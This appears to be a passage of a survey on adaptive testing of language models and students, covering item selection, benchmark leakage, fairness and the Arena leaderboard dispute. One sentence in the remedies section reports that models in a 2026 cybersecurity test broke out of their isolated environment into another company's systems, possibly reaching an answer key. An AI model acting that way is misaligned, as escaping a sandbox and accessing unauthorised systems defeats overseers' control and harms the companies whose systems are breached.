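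Finding rare failures takes far more items than estimating ability. If a model fails on one input in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures, so a developer may need fewer inputs by testing more heavily where failures are likely. If each input's chance of selection is known, the developer can still estimate the overall failure rate by giving less weight to inputs that were more likely to be selected.

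Zheng and colleagues warn that a model may do well on complex questions and still lack basic knowledge that matters for safety. They propose that future adaptive tests include a mandatory set of safety and basic-knowledge items, and that failing some of them would end the test. This ensures that every model is tested on the questions the developer considers critical, but it provides little information about rare failures on other questions. Even if a model passes 100 randomly chosen safety items, its failure rate on similar items could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

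### Content rules for model tests

Few adaptive evaluations of language models published in 2025 and 2026 appear to impose content rules. Hofmann and colleagues select items within each benchmark by information alone. Zheng and colleagues do the same, although their item bank covers several areas of medicine. Li and colleagues cite the maximum priority index in their ATLAS paper, so some researchers in the field know of the educational methods. Ling and colleagues list poor coverage among the main risks of more efficient evaluation.

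The educational methods would need little change. Many benchmarks already label their items by subject and often have much larger item banks than school tests. If the only rules are upper limits on the number of items from separate subjects, the relaxed quota method of Leung and colleagues is enough. If the rules overlap, for example because a safety test must balance type of harm, language and question format, the shadow test is the safer choice. Its extra computing time hardly matters, since Zheng and colleagues' models took about 14 seconds per question.

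The developer still has to set the quotas. In a school test, specialists decide how much each subject should count, whereas the number of items per subject in a benchmark may reflect how many questions were easy to collect. Professional law makes up 12 per cent of the MMLU items that Xie and colleagues used, and college physics less than 1 per cent. The usual MMLU score gives every subject equal weight, so a test that aims to reproduce it should have equal quotas.

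Quotas also do not give a separate score for each domain unless the test is long enough. A test of 100 MMLU items with equal quotas has fewer than two items per subject, far too few to score each subject separately. If every subject needed 37 items, the average in Zheng and colleagues' test, scoring 56 subjects separately would take about 2,070 items.

Linked scales could reduce this number. Xie and colleagues estimate an ability for each subject and one general ability, and penalise subject abilities that differ from the general one. Answers in one subject then help to estimate ability in the others, which makes the estimates more stable, particularly in subjects with few items. But a model with an unusual weakness in one subject will look better there than it is until it has answered enough items in that subject to outweigh the penalty.

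### Selecting for several abilities

Another option is to model several abilities and choose items that improve the estimates of all of them. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this on 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Their item response model has one general ability that affects every item and three further abilities that affect items to different degrees. They used a few answers from a new model to predict its scores on 112 tasks from which it had answered no items.

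They selected items by V-optimality, which minimises the average variance of the predictions for a set of target items. D-optimal selection reduces the joint uncertainty of the abilities, regardless of how many target items depend on each one. Suppose the answers so far provide information of 4 about mathematical ability and 1 about legal ability, so the variances of the estimates are 0.25 and 1. The next item can add 1 to the information about either ability. Of every 100 target items, 95 depend on mathematics and 5 on law.

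| Next item | Determinant | Reduction in variance | Reduction over 100 target items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 × 1 = 5 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 |
| Law | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 5 × 0.50 = 2.50 |

D-optimal selection chooses the law item, while V-optimal selection chooses the mathematics item. V-optimality therefore suits a developer who wants to predict average performance, while D-optimality suits one who wants to estimate every modelled ability reasonably well.

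With 16 items, Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on the unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. They also tried spreading the items evenly over the tasks, which is close to a domain quota. Adaptive V-optimal selection was consistently better, and with about 64 items or more, the even spread did no better than random selection. Quotas may still be useful, because Krumdick and colleagues measured the average error over many tasks, which can be small even if the predictions miss a serious weakness in one of them. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) also found an advantage for several abilities, with D-optimal selection.

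Neither criterion guarantees that a test covers every subject. If legal and medical items depend on the same modelled abilities, the procedure treats them as interchangeable and may give only legal or only medical items. The number of abilities is also hard to determine. Hofmann and colleagues tried two to five abilities within each benchmark and found no consistent improvement in fit. Some abilities, such as following the required answer format, may affect the answers but not be what the test is meant to measure. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) studies item selection with these nuisance abilities.

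Selecting items by cost can narrow coverage further. A question from one difficult reasoning task costs about 60 times as much to run as an MMLU question on world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's value by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it typically requires. This reduced the tokens needed for an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. But the rule favours tasks with short questions and answers, so a developer who also cares about long documents or multi-step reasoning should set a minimum number of items for those tasks. A shadow test can include the token budget as a constraint alongside these minimums.

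## Item reuse and leakage when models are tested adaptively

School tests limit how often each question appears because candidates can memorise questions and pass them on. Language models do not exchange information between tests, so an item that one model has answered can reach a later model only through the later model's training data or test environment. Only some of these routes depend on how often a test uses the item.

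### How items reach later models

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes of leakage. The training data may contain the item itself, for example because a developer scraped a website that hosts the benchmark. The training data may also contain the documents from which someone wrote the item, or the outcome that the item asks the model to predict. It may contain so many similar items that the model can answer a new one without the reasoning the test should measure. Finally, a model with access to files or the web may find the answer during the test. Keeping the items private prevents only the first of these.

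Testing can put private items into training data. An evaluator who tests a model on another company's servers sends the items to that company, which may keep them in its logs. A developer who studies the items its model failed may also train the next version on similar ones. Grading rules can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reproduced hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 computer tasks, although neither the instructions nor the earlier output contained them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task.

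Using each item less often reduces the share of leaked items in a test if every use carries a small, independent risk of a leak. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 models 40 items each from a private bank of 1,000, and each use has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the item. If the tests use all items evenly, each item appears four times and has a 4 per cent chance of leaking. If every model gets the same 40 items, each of those has a 63 per cent chance. Spreading use evenly leaks more items in total, about 39 compared with 25, but leaked items make up on average only 4 per cent of the next test instead of 63 per cent.

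The result reverses if one company hosts all 100 models and keeps every request. Using items evenly then gives the company the whole bank, while using a fixed subset gives it 40 items and leaves 960 in reserve. An evaluator worried about companies logging items should therefore count how many items each company has received, as well as how many tests each item has appeared in. If someone publishes the entire bank, every item is compromised regardless of its earlier exposure rate.

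### ATLAS

Li and colleagues report both accuracy and item use for ATLAS on five public benchmarks: HellaSwag (completing descriptions of everyday situations), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), ARC (science questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA. They took models' answers from a public leaderboard, then removed items that more than 95 per cent of models got right and items that hardly correlated with the total score. They calibrated the remaining items on 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark and kept another 386 to 521 models for testing.

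Li and colleagues split each bank into parts of at least 100 items because calibrating thousands of items at once would have taken too long. They calibrated each part separately, then used the models' results on all parts to put the parts on a common scale. This works well for language models because every model can answer every item, which is rarely possible with people.

ATLAS starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. It chooses each later item at random from the five unused items with the highest Fisher information, as in the randomesque method. After each answer, it re-estimates ability as the posterior mean. The table gives the results for the strictest of three stopping rules, which requires a standard error of 0.1. Errors are average distances from the values obtained with the whole bank. For both methods, the p-IRT estimator predicts the full-benchmark score.

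| Benchmark | Items per model | Error in ability | Same, 100 random items | Error in score, points | Same, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS estimates ability at least as accurately as a test of 100 random items, while using fewer items. Its advantage is smaller when estimating the full-benchmark score, and on GSM8K its error is larger than the shorter test alone would explain.

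The standard error of 0.1 is also too low on some benchmarks. If it were accurate, the average error in ability would be about 0.08. The actual error is larger, partly because Li and colleagues used different estimators for the short test and the whole bank. When both use the posterior mean, the error falls to 0.087 on HellaSwag but stays near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K.

### What the exposure figures show

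Across the three stopping rules, test overlap in ATLAS ranged from 11 to 24 per cent, and the reported average exposure rate stayed below 12 per cent. By the overlap formula, if a test used all 5,600 HellaSwag items evenly, two models given 41 items each would share about 0.7 per cent of their items. The actual figure was 11.3 per cent, about 15 times as high. This casts doubt on Li and colleagues' conclusion that ATLAS uses the banks broadly and does not rely too much on a few items.

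Dividing the test length by the overlap gives the size of an evenly used bank that would produce the same overlap:

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Overlap with even use | Actual overlap | Evenly used bank with the same overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.7% | 11.3% | 360 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 5.4% | 21.3% | 330 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 6.7% | 18.2% | 380 |
| ARC | 839 | 10.6% | 19.2% | 460 |
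| TruthfulQA | 627 | 7.7% | 17.3% | 280 |

By this measure, the HellaSwag bank offers no more variety than the WinoGrande bank, despite being more than five times as large. The overlap under ATLAS is still far below the 100 per cent of a fixed subset.

An average exposure rate cannot show whether a test relies on a few items, because the average over the whole bank always equals the test length divided by the bank size, whatever the selection rule. For HellaSwag, with 41 items per test and 5,600 in the bank, that is 0.7 per cent, but Li and colleagues report 3.9 per cent. Their formula averages over all items, so the two numbers should agree. The most likely explanation is that the reported average covers only items that appeared in at least one test. If so, ATLAS used about 1,060 items and left about 80 per cent of the bank unused.

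Every model starts with the same item, so at least one item in each bank must have an exposure rate of 100 per cent. On HellaSwag, that item alone accounts for 2.4 of the 11.3 percentage points of overlap. Choosing the first item at random from a longer list would remove most of this overlap with little loss, since nothing is yet known about the model's ability.

Li and colleagues also write that low exposure reduces the risk of memorisation and contamination. It can do little to reduce that risk for these five benchmarks, because all the items are already public. The figures matter more to a developer who tests successive versions of a model and tunes each one using the previous version's results, because overlap then indicates how much of the next test the developer has already seen.

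### When the bank is too small

Li and colleagues also ran ATLAS separately on individual MMLU subjects. With a target standard error of 0.1, exposure and overlap reached 100 per cent in seven subjects with 77 to 99 items each, including college chemistry, computer security and jurisprudence. Every model answered every item in these subjects, so the test was no longer adaptive.

The cause is the precision target, because a standard error of 0.1 requires a total information of 100. A bank of 94 items can provide that only if its items average 1.06 each, which takes a discrimination above 2 even if every item's difficulty matches the model's ability exactly. Picking each item at random from five candidates, instead of always taking the best one, does not reduce item reuse if the test needs the whole bank.

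Relaxing the target standard error reduces the overlap between tests somewhat but makes ability estimates less accurate. In college chemistry, a target of 0.3 cut the test from 77 items to about 18 and the overlap to 42 per cent, but the average error in ability rose from 0.03 to 0.12. Large item banks do much better. In professional law, which has 518 items after filtering, ATLAS met the strict target with an average of 27 items and an overlap of 18 per cent. An evaluator who wants precise scores for subjects with few items should run every item or write more.

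### How much leaked items raise scores

Several experiments in 2026 deliberately leaked test items to models. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four possible values, only one of which makes the program work. Nothing in the task reveals which value is right. Singh trained two copies of each model and gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task, only one copy had seen the answer. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of 25 per cent. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points.

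These tasks measure memory rather than skill because their answers are arbitrary. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) used real problems. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture that included 100 GSM8K items, then compared the change in accuracy on those items with the change on 100 held-out items. The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Many audits look for leaks by comparing scores on original and reworded items, which here would have detected only the 6-point difference between those gains.

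The effect of leakage on scores also depends on how many copies of the test items are in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on data with up to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Scores changed little with up to 10 copies but jumped at about 100. Additional training on fresh text weakened the effect.

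Rewording the problems removed the gain entirely, unlike in the other two experiments. The most likely reason is that the models were small, with at most 344 million parameters. They solved almost none of the problems without a leak, so they could reproduce a memorised solution but not adapt it. A single leaked copy may therefore do little harm, but results from such small models are weak evidence about much larger ones.

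Leaks can also raise scores on items that did not leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied near-duplicates, which are training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. In the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, they found near-duplicates of every item in the programming benchmark MBPP and of at least 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these near-duplicates.

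To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues took half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and added four near-duplicates of each item to 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for real data. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data, was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without any duplicates. This held for three models, although for one, part of the difference came from the comparison model getting worse. A low exposure rate therefore gives an item limited protection if similar items have leaked.

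### Whether leaks change rankings

Higher scores do not change a ranking if all models gain equally. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared each model's accuracy on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The gap between original and paraphrased accuracy was 18.7 points larger for these models than for a clean model, while models trained only on legitimate practice items differed from the clean model by close to zero.

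The rankings of 47 public models on original items and on paraphrases correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But two models deliberately trained on GSM8K's test items fell 10 and 17 places when Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrases. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when some models gained about 16 points more than others.

Opoku and Banahene's experiment weakens this result, because memorising items can also raise scores on their paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng's second comparison avoids most of this problem by using newly written items. In it, the rankings correlated at 0.972 overall but only at 0.862 on HellaSwag, although the change of items explains some of the drop. The models were also older ones, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

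Newer models show much larger differences in exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, models that have had only the first phase of training, on 20 benchmarks. After each answer the model continued to write, and the researchers counted a test item as leaked if the model reproduced the full question and reference answer without having seen them in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80 per cent of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated the averages with every leaked item marked wrong:

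| Model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the correction, ERNIE falls from first to last, with at most 4 per cent on HumanEval. The table shows that ERNIE's lead may come entirely from leaked items. It doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the correction is harsh and the model could surely have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. Xiao and Cheng's reassurance holds for models with similar exposure, which an evaluator can't assume for new models.

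Leaked items bias the ability estimate in an adaptive test, and the standard error does not reflect this bias. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1 and a model has memorised a tenth of the items it receives. The procedure raises the difficulty until the model gets about half of all its items right. The model is then solving 44 per cent of the unfamiliar items, so the estimate is about 0.22 too high. If it has memorised a quarter, the estimate is 0.69 too high. Giving more items from the same bank shrinks the standard error but not the bias.

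Leaks can also distort selection. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated this for whole subjects and benchmarks rather than single items. For one MMLU subject, the researchers inflated the scores of 30 per cent of the models by a fifth of the score range. An entropy-based selection rule then chose that subject at a median of 10th place instead of 57th, because the inflated scores were harder to predict from the other subjects. Three other rules never placed it among their first five choices.

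### Remedies

Exposure caps are easy to add to a model test, for example with van der Linden and Veldkamp's eligibility method. A cap reduces the risk of items leaking through logs and of developers tuning on results, if different companies receive different items. It doesn't help with a public benchmark or when the item bank is too small for the target precision.

Private item banks address the most direct route to leakage, which is why Zheng and colleagues used a non-public bank of medical questions. However, calibration can expose a private bank far more than the adaptive tests do. If the evaluator calibrates the bank on 100 models, each item appears 100 times before adaptive testing starts. The evaluator can avoid sending items to outside companies by calibrating on open-weight models, which run on the evaluator's own computers. But open-weight models may be weaker than the models under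 test, which makes the difficulty of the hardest items uncertain.

Keeping test items private also does not stop a model from finding answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the test environment and reviewing the record of what the model did. In July 2026, however, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key there. Because this kind of leak depends on the run, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to report it with each score instead of certifying the benchmark once.

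A school can rotate its item banks, reusing each after a few years, because candidates forget the items and new candidates take their place. Leaked text can stay in models' training data indefinitely, so an evaluator should not reuse a bank that may have leaked. Evaluators need new items ready before models trained on the old ones arrive. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks continuously or drawing items at random from a growing pool.

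An evaluator can also retire items that become easier than their calibrated difficulty predicts. Detecting the change requires enough answers to each item, which conflicts with keeping exposure low. Suppose a leak raises the success rate on an item from 50 to 75 per cent among models of the same ability. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this takes about 30 answers. If the item appears in 0.7 per cent of tests, collecting 30 answers takes about 4,000 tests, by which time the leak may have affected many scores. The evaluator can shorten the wait by giving suspicious items to every new model as unscored extras, but this increases their exposure.

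Drift is also ambiguous evidence of leakage, because an item may become easier when newer models have learned the subject. Comparing original and paraphrased items can raise false alarms too. Xiao and Cheng's comparison flagged 215 of 3,691 items, but mostly because the paraphrases differed in difficulty, and removing the flagged items did not change the ranking.

Generated items could replace leaked ones faster than human-written items could, but they need their own calibration. Even a paraphrase needs new parameter estimates, because rewording an item can change its difficulty. On HellaSwag, models with no known leak scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items than on the originals.

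Leaked items can also affect scores on new items made from the same template. In one of Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on regenerated versions of half of the MuSR items raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy would probably also rise on fresh puzzles from the same generator, so regeneration may not be enough when a model has learned a benchmark's pattern, although Angulo and colleagues list it as a remedy. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results on a different benchmark that tests the same skill and on which the model scores well above chance. If a new model improves only on the original benchmark, it has probably learned the format rather than the skill.

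## Comparability and perceived fairness

Even when a test balances its content and limits item use, candidates answer different questions, often cannot return to earlier ones, and get many answers wrong. They may complain that scores from different questions are not comparable, that the test denies them something they value, or that the score itself is wrong. Only some of these complaints concern measurement error:

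| Objection | Matter of perception | Matter of measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates get different questions | If the calibration is sound | If item parameters are wrong or the content differs |
| Candidates cannot change answers | Loss of a familiar freedom | Careless mistakes stay in the score |
| Early questions decide the result | In part | If early items count for more, or the test is short |
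| Half the answers are wrong | It feels like failing | If discouraged candidates stop trying |
| Some candidates stop at a good moment | – | Yes, usually small |
| Some questions take longer | – | Yes, under a strict time limit |

An item response model corrects for differences in difficulty, so different questions can give comparable scores. This can be checked by giving the same people an adaptive and a conventional test. In *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing*, 1,432 students at three Dutch medical schools took both, and the results correlated at 0.834. This is a good result, because two tests that each have a reliability of 0.85 would correlate at no more than 0.85 even if they measured exactly the same ability.

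Such evidence may not persuade people who see identical questions as part of fairness. In a 2024 dissertation on adaptive testing, Akhtar reports that Japanese education officials question the method because students in their system are expected to attempt the same questions at the same time.

### Early mistakes and the bar on changing answers

Schools teach students to check their answers and to skip hard questions and come back to them. Wainer points out that most adaptive tests allow neither, because each answer determines the next item.

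Being unable to change an earlier answer can affect the score. Suppose an adaptive test has 20 items with a discrimination of 1, all at the candidate's level. The standard error is 0.45, and one careless mistake lowers the ability estimate by about 0.2. A mistake would lower the estimate by about as much on a longer fixed test with the same standard error, but the candidate could go back and correct it.

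Many candidates also believe that the first few questions decide the result. This is wrong if all items have the same discrimination, because the final estimate then depends on which items the candidate answered and how many were right, whatever the order. In the two-parameter model, however, an answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, and maximum-information selection tends to give the most discriminating items first. A mistake on an early item with a discrimination of 2 then counts twice as much as one on a later item with a discrimination of 1. Stratification by discrimination reverses this by giving the most discriminating items last.

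After an early mistake, the procedure also chooses items that are too easy, and *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* describes this as a cascade of inappropriate selections. The ability estimate can recover over a long test, but a short test may end before it does. Akhtar cites a 2009 study by Rulison and Loken in which early mistakes caused strong candidates to be considerably underestimated.

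Honest corrections would reduce the test's efficiency only slightly. In the 20-item example, a corrected answer moves the estimate by 0.2, and an item whose difficulty is 0.2 away from the candidate's level provides only 1 per cent less information than one that matches it.

The greater risk is that a candidate answers wrongly on purpose, receives very easy items, and then corrects everything at the end. If the 20 items are all three units below the candidate's ability, the chance of a perfect record is 38 per cent, and the maximum-likelihood estimate for a perfect record is infinite. A test maker can prevent this by letting candidates revise only within a block of items and making their answers final before the procedure selects the next block.

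### Multistage tests

A multistage test adapts only between blocks. Everyone might start with the same ten items of medium difficulty and then get either an easy or a hard block of ten. Candidates can skip items and change answers within each block. Subject experts can also read every possible test in advance, which is impossible when a procedure selects items one by one. This is a major reason testing organisations often choose a multistage design when they replace a fixed test, as happened with the American examination for accountants.

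This loses some precision. Suppose a candidate has an ability of 1 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. The easy, medium and hard items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.

| 20-item test | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All items medium | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| Medium block, then hard block | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| Medium block, then easy block | 4.4 | 0.48 |
| Every item at the candidate's level | 11.3 | 0.30 |

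The last row is an upper limit, since the candidate's level isn't known at the start. The two-stage test gives about a fifth less information than that limit, a loss that about four more well-matched items would make up. It does worse than a fixed test if it sends the candidate to the wrong block. If candidates need at least six right answers to get the hard block, about 2 per cent of candidates at this level are sent to the wrong one.

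### When half the answers are wrong

When items can't be answered by guessing, candidates get about half of them wrong under maximum-information selection. Students who usually get 80 or 90 per cent right may think they are failing. Multiple-choice tests are less discouraging, because with a guessing parameter of 0.25 the most informative item is one the candidate has a 68 per cent chance of getting right.

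The pioneers of adaptive testing expected the opposite reaction. Wainer quotes a 1983 prediction that everyone would be "challenged but not discouraged". Early studies claimed that adaptive tests were more motivating and caused less anxiety than fixed ones, according to *The Effect of Computerized Adaptive Testing on Motivation and Anxiety* (Akhtar, Silfiasari and colleagues, 2022).

Later findings are mixed. *Effects of Test Mode and Medium on Elementary School Students’ Test Experience* describes a 2011 experiment by Ortner and Caspers in which people prone to test anxiety did worse on an adaptive test than on a fixed one. Adaptive tests may therefore put anxious people at a disadvantage, which would affect the accuracy of their scores as well as their comfort. The experiment had only 110 participants, all students at one German school. The same review calls the evidence on how test formats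 affect young readers' anxiety inconclusive.

The Dutch medical students found the adaptive test harder than the conventional one, but most reported that they persisted, managed the task adequately and concentrated well. This suggests a test can feel difficult without making people give up. However, only 526 of the 1,658 students who received the questionnaire answered it, and those who disliked the test may have been less likely to reply.

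A simple remedy is to aim for a higher success rate, though the test must then be longer. The table shows how many items give the same precision as 16 items with a 50% chance of success, assuming equal discrimination and no guessing.

| Target success rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 60% | 17 |
| 70% | 19 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 90% | 44 |

A target of 60 or even 70 per cent therefore requires few extra items. A test maker can also use easy items for only part of the test. Eight items at 80 per cent and eleven at 50 per cent provide as much information as the original 16 and make the test three items longer. The weakest candidates, who may need encouragement most, benefit only if the bank contains items that are easy enough for them.

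Whether easier items improve motivation is less clear. Akhtar summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Rios of ways to increase effort in tests that have no consequences for the candidate. External incentives worked best, followed by making the test more relevant, while changing the test's design had a negligible effect. Making a test easier is therefore a doubtful way to increase effort, but it may still be worthwhile if it makes the test less unpleasant.

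Explaining the selection rule takes only a few minutes. Candidates who know that the test gets harder when they do well have less reason to take a run of difficult questions as a sign of failure. Ortner and Caspers gave half of their participants a short explanation of adaptive selection, and those participants scored better than those given only the standard instructions. An explanation cannot correct an unsound score, so test makers should not rely on it when the complaint is about measurement error.

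### Stopping rules and time limits

In the 1990s, candidates taking the computerised GRE had to answer a minimum number of items and could then let the time run out. They could keep answering while the questions looked easy and stop at the first one they expected to get wrong. O'Neill (1996), in *Score Inflation due to Examinee Control of a Stopping Rule*, tested this strategy on real answers from a 90-item adaptive test by cutting off each record just before the first wrong answer once the minimum had been reached.

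The strategy raised the average ability estimate by about 0.1 when the minimum was low, but lowered it by about the same amount when the minimum was high, because candidates then lost the chance of a later run of right answers. A gain of 0.2 or more occurred about 1 per cent of the time, which could matter to someone just below a pass mark. O'Neill understood that the GRE had since changed its procedures.

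Rules for unfinished tests can create similar problems. Wainer reports that in 1997 one ETS programme began to score any candidate who had answered at least 80 per cent of the items. Researchers then found that candidates who finished would have scored higher on average if ETS had counted only the first 80 per cent of their answers. ETS dropped the rule and counted unanswered items as wrong.

Some candidates run out of time because their questions take longer. Bridgeman and Cline (2004), in *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores*, examined results from more than 100,000 people who took the GRE. About half would have had to guess on the last six questions of the analytical section to finish in time, and strong candidates had to guess even more because their questions typically took longer.

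Test takers who got a disproportionate number of time-consuming questions appeared to score lower than others of comparable ability. Bridgeman and Cline caution that this is hard to establish, because time-consuming questions also tend to be difficult. The usual scoring model corrects for difficulty but not for time, so a test maker has to relax the time limit or balance the expected time across test takers. A shadow test can do the latter by treating expected time as a constraint.

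Tests that stop once they reach a target precision give some candidates more questions than others, and Akhtar warns that candidates in standardised examinations will question whether this is fair. Giving every candidate the same number of questions avoids this complaint.

### The dispute over Arena's sampling

Developers of language models, the companies that buy access to them and the public all have an interest in fair scores. The best-known dispute over fairness concerns Arena, previously called LMArena and Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates each model's score from these votes with the Bradley-Terry model. It chooses which two models to show rather than which question to ask.

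Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these comparisons, which Arena calls battles. They measured a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles in which it took part. From January to March 2025, the highest rate reached by a single model was 34 per cent for Google and OpenAI, 22 per cent for xAI, 18 per cent for Meta and 3.3 per cent for Reka, a smaller company. These are single-day peaks, so they may exaggerate the lasting difference between companies. Over the whole study period, OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 per cent.

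Sampling a model more often makes its score more precise but does not in itself raise the score. Against evenly matched opponents of known strength, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 11 points on Arena's scale, and 10,000 votes give about 3.5. The direct benefit to companies is access to data, because a company whose model answers more prompts learns more about what Arena's users ask.

To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objects in its reply that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, so the experiment does not measure gains on the leaderboard itself. The result still makes such gains plausible, since Arena's users wrote similar prompts.

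Singh and colleagues also found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many scores favours versions that were lucky with their votes. If 27 identical versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. It also argues that choosing the best version is an improvement rather than a bias if the versions really differ.

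The two sides largely agree on the facts about sampling. Arena confirms that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience. Part of the dispute over open models comes from different definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent for open-source models and gave 40.9 per cent for open models. Singh and colleagues' totals for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 per cent.

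They also disagree about whether private testing followed a public policy. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had announced that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. Arena promised only after the criticism to state explicitly that every company could test several versions.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to return to a sampling method that its organisers had proposed, which favours pairs of models with few votes or uncertain results. They are asking for more adaptive selection, because choosing pairs by how much information they provide would prevent Arena from favouring models for their popularity. Companies would still receive unequal amounts of data, since a new model with an uncertain score would appear more often.

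Both sides have interests in the outcome. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. Arena has since become a large business that sells evaluations to model developers. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena was valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026, when it described itself as a neutral third party.

### What Arena changed

In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and the release of all votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. In the same month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. This reduces the influence of frequently sampled models on the scores but also widens the confidence intervals, so more models tie. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of privately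 tested models as preliminary until they had received enough votes after release.

Arena still samples models unequally. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes the chance of selecting a public model as typically uniform, with increases for new or leading models. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Both versions promise a fraction of the data, whereas the 2025 policy promised all the votes.

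Both also state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the sampling probabilities. Reweighting can correct for how often battles occur, but not for a company's choice of which private result to publish or for training on Arena's prompts.

Companies may still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but Arena completes every test of a public model and publishes the score. The right to withdraw resembles the GRE candidate's control over when to stop. This right does less harm if a model must collect new votes after release.

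### Anchor items, published rules and replayable logs

Adaptive benchmarks raise the same issues as Arena. Ling and colleagues warn that different test paths make models harder to compare and results harder to reproduce. Evaluators can address this with anchor items, a published selection rule and a complete log of each test.

Anchor items are items that every model answers, so models can be compared on them directly, without relying on calibration. They also help put tests from different dates on one scale. If a model's ability on the anchor items differs clearly from its ability on the adaptive items, the calibration may be faulty.

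A small anchor set can reveal only large differences between models. The standard error of the difference between two models' pass rates can be up to 16 percentage points with 20 anchor items and up to 5 with 200. Every model answers the anchor items, so their exposure rate is 100 per cent, and the evaluator should keep them private and replace them gradually.

If two models are still available, an evaluator can settle a dispute about their having received different questions by having each model answer the other's items. This is impractical with people. For example, if two models answered 50 items each and had 10 in common, another 40 answers from each would give 90 common items.

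A published selection rule lets developers check whether the evaluator treated their model like the others only if the rule is specific enough to predict what the evaluator will do. People outside Arena cannot verify whether a particular sampling rate follows from an adjustment for user experience, but they could easily check a rule that set the rate from the number of votes and the standard error.

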